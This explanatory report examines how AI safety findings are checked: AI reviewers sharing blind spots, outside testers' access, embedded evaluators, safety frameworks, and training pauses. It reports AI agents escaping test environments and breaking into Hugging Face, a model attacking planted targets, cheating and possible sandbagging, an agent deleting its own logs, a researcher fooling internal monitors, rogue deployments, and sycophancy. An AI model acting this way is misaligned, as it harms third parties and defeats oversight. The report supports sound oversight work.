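Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same failures. They read the raw logs and found no significant attempt to cheat. The failures came from poor judgement, which a monitor looking for dishonesty would not catch.

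### When the checker shares the blind spot

Developers may want models to do more of the checking as the queue grows. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the reviewers listed the fatal objections among minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers deserved rejection, so this doesn't show whether it could recognise good work.

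Models did better at checking facts. In five cases, a subordinate agent misreported a result, and the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check, caught the error each time. Checks like these can work even if both agents run on the same model, because the checking agent compares a claim with a record.

Judgements are harder to check with another model, since models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces.

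Changing the type of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, even when they used more computation. Disagreement among the human raters might explain some of these apparent errors.

Suppose agents produce 100 research results, of which 20 are seriously wrong, and a checker passes all the correct ones. If it independently catches 80% of the errors, four wrong results get through, or about 5% of those it passes. Now suppose half the errors come from a blind spot that the checker shares with the agents. It catches eight of the other ten, so 12 wrong results get through, or about 13% of those it passes. A second checker with the same blind spot would lower that share only to about 12%.

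*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing work with critical errors, even without any sabotage. Much of this research involves questions that are hard to supervise, so neither people nor other agents might notice the errors. The developer would then train its next model with false confidence.

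The best protection is to have people check a random sample of the results that the models passed. In the example, a sample of 50 would contain about two errors if the AI checker were independent and six or seven if it shared the first model's blind spot. Checking the sample takes 200 hours at four hours per result, but it can show whether the blind spot is shared, which another round of AI review can't. Developers can also give the AI checker the raw data instead of the finished report, so that it is less likely to accept the first model's reasoning.

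### Acting before the checks are finished

Some findings justify action while they are still unconfirmed. A precaution is worth taking if

chance that the finding is real × harm it would prevent during the check > cost of the precaution

Acting on a finding that has a 27% chance of being real is worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent is at least 3.7 times the cost of acting. If pausing a test run for four hours wastes $2,000 of computing time, the developer should pause it if the run could otherwise do more than about $7,400 of damage. Withdrawing a product that earns $6 million a day would cost $1 million over the same four hours, so the potential damage would have to be at least about $3.7 million.

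The case for acting before verifying a finding is strongest when irreversible harm may already be happening. Examples include signs that an agent has reached an outside network, signs that someone is stealing model weights, and a working jailbreak for weapons instructions on a public model. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, as Anthropic did when it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations while it reviewed them.

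A suspected flaw in a model that nobody is using can wait for the full set of checks, as long as these finish before the next decision. Public claims about how one model compares with another can also wait.

Precautions should be narrow and easy to reverse. If the team in the opening example stopped a run for four hours after every finding, it would lose 196 hours of running time to the 49 false ones. Cutting off network access or limiting who can use the model may be enough. Retraining the model immediately is riskier, because it can stop the behaviour from appearing in the test without removing its cause. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against what they write in their reasoning, since such training could lead them to conceal their intentions. The team should save a copy of the model and its records before changing anything, because the change could leave it with nothing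 to verify.

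## Giving outside testers access, time and compute

Outside testers can check a developer's findings independently, but they need the developer's permission to see most of what they want to examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developers. The other three, all from 2025, covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, the terms the two sides agree on before testing limit what the tester can conclude.

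### The terms of a test

For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

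The table lists the main terms a tester has to negotiate.

| Term | What nobody can conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The version that customers will get | That the results apply to the released model |
| Safeguards off | That a refused task is beyond the model's ability |
| Safeguards on | That the finished product would stop an attacker |
| Reasoning traces | That the model was trying to do well |
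| Internal records | That the model behaves the same way in the company's own work |
| Compute | That a behaviour is rare |
| Help from the company's engineers | That a low score reflects the model and not a faulty set-up |
| Enough weeks | That the model would still fail after the tester had improved the tools and prompts |
| The right to publish | That a lack of bad news means the testers found nothing bad |

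Scores alone can't show whether a model is unable to do a task or is failing it on purpose. In METR's 2025 test of GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning traces helped to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI also completed a checklist of assurances, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A checklist takes both sides little time, but the tester has to trust the developer's answers.

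Some terms of a tester's access are less useful without others. A tester with unlimited compute but no reasoning traces can run a task 10,000 times and still not know why the model fails it. Full internal records also help less if the tester has only one week, which is enough time to read only a tiny part of them.

### How much time a short test leaves

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Halving a testing window reduces the amount of testing by more than half, because some of the work takes a fixed amount of time.

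In a hypothetical example, three testers spend three days setting up and two writing their report, and the company takes another three to review it. A window of ten working days leaves two days for testing, while 20 working days leaves 12. If each tester reads for eight hours a day and each transcript takes ten minutes, the team can read 288 transcripts in the short window and 1,728 in the long one. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1% after the short test and 0.17% after the long one.

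Testers who already know a developer's software spend less time setting up, so the developer can get more from a short testing period by using the same organisation again. However, this makes the organisation more dependent on the developer.

Many of METR's recent projects were not tied to a release date. Its list of publications, *Updates*, includes two three-week exercises. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR staff member attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the second, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. In both exercises, the testers found vulnerabilities that were new to them.

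The Anthropic exercise needed access that an ordinary release test doesn't provide. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher worked inside the company, acted in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, because these models need to reason in writing to do hard tasks. Three weeks of one person's work produced a list of faults to fix and an estimate of how much they mattered.

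Testers cannot answer some questions with a pre-release test, however long it runs. METR considers it impossible for a traditional pre-release test to show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR now thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than tests of a single model at its release. Its first such assessment, in February and March 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and included non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says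 the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

### Reviewing the developer's own assessment

A tester with less access can review the developer's own report on the risks of its models. This takes much less compute than running new experiments, because the tester reviews evidence the developer has already gathered. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. METR's job was to judge whether the evidence supported that conclusion.

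Reviewers can also check what the company has removed from a public report. Readers of the public version can't tell whether a passage was cut to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted original and considered whether it agreed with the public reasons for the cuts.

An unredacted report can still leave out a great deal of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on private evidence that it only summarised, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects,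 but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave such evidence out of the report.

These reviews have also come too late to affect a release. METR published that review on 8 May, and it published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November. At that pace, a model can be in use for two or three months before outsiders comment on the argument for its safety. The comments can still improve the next report or expose a weak argument that the company intends to use again.

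Reviews of chemical and biological risk are at an earlier stage. *Review of the CB risk determination* objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its non-public evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1, although the company relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own judgement. It argues that a third party should receive all the non-public data behind the decision, have its follow-up questions answered, and publish its conclusions. SecureBio has tried something similar with an Anthropic risk report. It has also published formal principles for staying independent of the developers it assesses, as *Five Things* (2026) noted in July.

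### What government testers add

The American and British governments first tested a model together in 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is the AI Security Institute.

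FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. On biological research questions it did worse than human experts, but it beat them in some cases when the testers gave it bioinformatics software. Testing the model without the software would not have revealed this. The testers also got past the safeguards and obtained answers the model should have refused to give.

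Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the governments published their results on 19 November. Customers therefore could not read the findings for the first four weeks, though Anthropic may have received them earlier. A short delay before publication can be useful if the company needs time to fix a flaw, as with the weaknesses CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

A government can test models using knowledge of weapons that it wouldn't share with a company or a non-profit, and it doesn't need the developer's money. But the American tests depended on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Much like METR, a government body that needs a company's consent may get less access next time if it publishes something damaging or asks for too much.

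### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its competitors.

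Anthropic announced the details on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Other organisations get less access, and NDTV describes three tiers of it.

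| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In the second and third tiers, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it covers. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

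METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Without customer data, it can't check for itself how often Claude misbehaves in customers' work, so it has to rely on tests and evidence from Anthropic's internal use.

The limit on sharing architectural details may matter more. In its spring assessment of the four companies, METR concluded that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because architectural information showed that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If Anthropic changed the architecture so that a model could do this without writing, the monitoring might stop working, and the embedded team might not learn of the change. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share architectural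 details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic would therefore still decide what to share in the cases where an independent check would be most useful.

In a separate project, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR found that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, and attributed much of the faster development to AI itself.

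Outsiders could not have measured this acceleration from released models alone. The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and METR's staff disagreed on some points. McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and made the work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was describing. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take the central estimate partly on trust.

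OpenAI matched Amodei's pledge within days and put it into practice in its November terms for Apollo and three other outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, called the commitment excellent but thinks assessors at both Anthropic and OpenAI get less access than an employee would. He notes that both companies have intellectual property to protect, which makes such access expensive and annoying to provide even for a company with nothing else to hide.

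### Who controls the report

A company that can block outside testers from publishing can make a flawed model look good by releasing only favourable reports and not disclosing the others. For example, a developer might hire three organisations to test a flawed model, each with an independent 80% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one misses it, giving the developer a favourable report to publish, is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the developer instead hired one organisation that could publish whatever it found, the chance of a misleading favourable report would be 20%.

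Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence in September. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said the companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, and its announcement a week later gave it no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

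Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

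The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a description of the training method that taught a model to cheat might help a competitor and also be the most important finding in the report. Reuters saw a contract that forbids publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A contract like this could let the company withhold such a finding without claiming any right to edit the report's conclusions.

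METR's experience with OpenAI has varied. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In the later Hugging Face inquiry, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

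Covering several companies at once gives a tester some protection. None of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had the right to approve the industry-level publication. METR has since proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may be less frank about a missed warning with a manager in the room. Having company staff observe the embedded teams at work, a measure under discussion in October, could also make employees less frank.

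### Money, people and secrets

METR probably has more money than most testers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every day and a half in the first half of that year. METR takes donations from foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and pooled funds, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers.

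METR does accept a large amount of free model use from the companies it evaluates. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 worth, and $71 million would pay for more than 170 inquiries of that size, so METR could probably afford to buy its own access to public models. But only the developer can supply unreleased models. A tester who needs the next model from the same company has a reason to phrase a harsh finding gently, even if the company isn't paying them.

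According to Clubic, Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR's funding meets the financial condition well, but an evaluator that works in the company's office and on its hardware can't be fully independent operationally. Developers also choose their own evaluators, so each could pick the least demanding of several honest organisations without any of them lowering its standards.

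Evaluators are harder to find than funding. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership, policy and operations teams. If four developers each wanted six METR evaluators who worked with no other developer, METR would need 24, almost its entire technical staff. Anthropic already keeps its six METR evaluators separate from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Another measure under discussion, barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, would protect secrets but worsen the shortage.

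Six evaluators are also few for Anthropic, which had nearly 900 employees per evaluator at the end of September. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

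His objection is strongest if the aim is to certify everything the company does. The two monitoring exercises found real faults with one or two people in three weeks because each addressed a narrow question. Six people working in pairs could investigate perhaps a dozen such questions a year and still have time to read incident reports. A developer can help by giving them a searchable record and an engineer who knows where things are, which costs much less than providing 20 more desks. But the evaluators should choose the questions, because otherwise the company could direct them to areas it has already checked.

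METR has tried to discourage people from expecting too much of it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says the organisation never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. How much METR expands its work as an outside tester depends partly on whether governments require access and whether it can hire people without neglecting its research on measuring dangerous abilities.

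Every outside tester also adds another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

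Testers' mistakes can also hurt third parties. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its IPO filing, blames an outside testing partner for leaving internet access on during its cybersecurity tests, against instructions. By the end of August, METR's initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

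These risks are a good reason to run the most sensitive tests on the developer's hardware. Embedded evaluators work this way, so unreleased models and internal records can stay inside the company. Testing the filters on a public product reveals much less, so an outside firm can do it from its own office with little added risk.

### From voluntary terms to legal duties

Most of these arrangements are voluntary so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in September, provides for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions on how to carry them out, according to RBC-Ukraine. A company could satisfy such a general promise with six people for a year or one consultant for a week. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection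 for evaluators from company retaliation.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, which could mean anything from typing questions into a finished model to inspecting its weights and internal records. Typing questions may be enough for a minor update. But if evaluators could do only that with a new model that has dangerous abilities, they couldn't reach most of the conclusions in the first table above.

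Amodei wants American law to go further. Three of the five principles in his November essay concern outside scrutiny or the information needed for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. KTVU quoted him as proposing "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". According to Mathur, regulators could act on the results, and the embedded evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate.

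A legal duty to give testers access would prevent a company from withdrawing cooperation in response to a critical report. Licensing could also set minimum standards for testers' skills and security. It would do less for independence if each company could still choose a licensed firm and pay it directly. A regulator could instead assign the firms and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that no tester's income depended on pleasing the company it was testing.

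Mandatory testing would also increase demand for specialists who are already scarce. If the law required a full test of every new model next year, testers might have to use the same checklist for all of them, and the companies would quickly learn what was on it. Requiring tests of only the most capable models at first would give testers time to hire and train people.

Zvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that testing or auditing would constrain developers. He points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and that a company could game a required risk report if it wanted to. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and has a separate internal policy. An auditor who saw only the framework would learn whether Anthropic had met its legal obligations, but not necessarily how it decides what to train and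 release.

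## Turning evidence into training and deployment decisions

The invented coding agent introduced earlier sometimes deleted its own logs. Researchers confirmed two genuine cases in 6,000 sessions, and the monitor caught 82% of the deletions that engineers provoked. Executives can't do much with those figures until someone applies them to the product. If customers run a million sessions a month, the agent would delete logs in about 333 of them, and the monitor would miss about 60 of those deletions.

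Both estimates are rough. The researchers read only the sessions a filter had marked as odd, so they may have missed other deletions, and the monitor may do worse on deletions nobody asked for. The risk report, the developer's written account of a model's dangers, should include the estimate of 60 and these reasons to doubt it. If the report includes only the claim that the monitor catches most log deletions, an executive can't tell whether the monitor misses six a month or 6,000.

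Internal reviewers then look for gaps between the evidence and the conclusion. They might ask whether logs that the agent can't change would make the 60 misses harmless, and have engineers check. The reviewers usually only advise. An executive decides and should write down the conditions. The executive might release the agent with those logs in place and suspend it if staff confirm far more than the 270 or so attempted deletions a month that the monitor should catch. If staff confirm 1,000 in the first week, the original estimate was wrong, and they can suspend the agent without another meeting.

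### Three safety frameworks

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two levels of capability for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

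Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on regular risk reports and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Risks described in its regular risk reports | A model reaching High or Critical | A warning that a model is close to a Critical Capability Level |
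| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils that review the safety case |
| Who may object | The board, and staff through anonymous reports | A board committee, which can reverse the decision | The councils, by withholding approval |
| What may be waived | A delay, if Anthropic has no significant lead | Some safeguards, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them | Measures that Google thinks work only if the whole industry adopts them |

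None of the three companies gives an outsider the final decision, and all three allow themselves to do less on safety if competitors do less. OpenAI places the most conditions on this exception. It has to announce that it is using the exception and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended vague early frameworks as first versions that companies could try out and improve. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggested that critics focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the open questions.

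The 2026 incidents exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which required the company to minimise risks during development only for models rated Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing, was rated High for cybersecurity, so the requirement did not apply even though the harm happened during development. In August OpenAI promised to update the framework to cover training and deployment together.

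### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe.

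Anthropic replaced the pledge with a weaker one. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a discussion of a fictional scenario, quotes an appendix to the new policy. If Anthropic has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. A company two months ahead might therefore have to wait up to two months, while one level with its rivals wouldn't have to wait at all.

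Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company doesn't reduce the risk from the others. But companies are most tempted to skip safeguards when the race is close, which is when the new policy requires the least. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried that moving away from fixed thresholds would let danger build up gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

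Amodei says other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices to compete for recruits. If he is right, those companies should also find it easier to drop a practice when Anthropic drops it.

### Between full release and none

A developer that doubts a model's safety can limit who uses it, remove some of its functions, keep it for internal use, test it for longer or stop training it. Limiting who uses it can greatly reduce misuse. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone who would use the model for a serious attack. Ten million customers would include about 100 such people, while 2,000 accounts chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of including even one. Vetting users should lower that chance further, leaving stolen or shared access as the main danger.

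Anthropic chose this option for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The post also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

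The restriction also kept the model from many people who could have used it for defence. OpenAI argued against reserving such systems for a small group of approved partners (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). It wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, with tighter controls on the more powerful tools. By November the two companies' practices had become more similar. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers.

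### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a high-level goal.

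OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model was Critical. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already preparing customers for the release. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* quotes him saying the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", but "hopefully not too long".

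OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

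OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. Most customers got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while a small group of testers got access to its full abilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders that access through the Daybreak Blue programme.

To support the release, OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from the earlier test in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed this evaluation around an incident it already knew about, and a model that recognised the set-up might behave well only in the test.

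The limited release delayed parts of Astra's development by several weeks. OpenAI also accepted interruptions to legitimate work and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), used significant compute to monitor customers' sessions.

In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) asked whether OpenAI had acted in time, since its agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, OpenAI was protecting its customers better than it was protecting outside companies from its own tests.

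### Models that never reached customers

OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. The decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when having no new model would have been especially awkward.

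Shelving an upgrade is cheaper than withdrawing a product, because customers still have the old model. OpenAI lost whatever extra revenue GPT-6.1 would have brought in. It had already spent the money on training, which shouldn't have affected the decision but probably made it harder. OpenAI kept developing new models, and the figures it published in November included one for GPT-6.2.

Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Unlike shelving a release, this ended the risk from internal use. But deactivation also makes it harder to study what went wrong, unless the company keeps a secure copy for researchers.

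### Pausing and delaying training

OpenAI had promised to pause development of any model that reached Critical until it had better safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each workload before letting it resume.

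The two-week halt to reinforcement learning was in addition to this. OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, while it tested new controls on smaller runs. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Pausing by workload is less disruptive than stopping everything, and it let safety research resume early. But it depends on engineers correctly judging which workloads are dangerous, and before July they had misjudged some.

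Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks as a precaution. Besides moving staff and securing its computing clusters, the company has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its software and networks, Mathur reports. It also now assesses how major changes to its algorithms affect safety and monitoring before using them in training. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

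A six-week delay is substantial by Amodei's account, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago, so six weeks of lost work now sets it back about as much as twelve weeks would have then. But smaller-scale research has continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so Anthropic will recover some of the lost progress.

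Outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day the essay came out, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

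### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that bars staff from using a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after its training ends. They can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one, and to give people time to study the new model first.

The delay sets research back by less than two weeks, because staff can keep using the previous model and lose only what the new one would have added. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, and this would have a much larger effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If both had counted as major advances and their training had also finished 48 days apart, a 60-day wait would have kept Opus 5.5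 out of capability research until after Mythos 5.2 had finished training. Anthropic would always have been doing research with a model at least one generation old. Amodei would apply the wait only to significantly more powerful models, so its effect depends largely on how the agency defines "significantly".

The exemption for safety work is hard to police, because some projects count as both safety and capability research. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not call for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. An embedded evaluator with access to the job records could do both.

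### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's automated tests of a new version of its model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to approve a release, and it launched the model because of the positive results. The company later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

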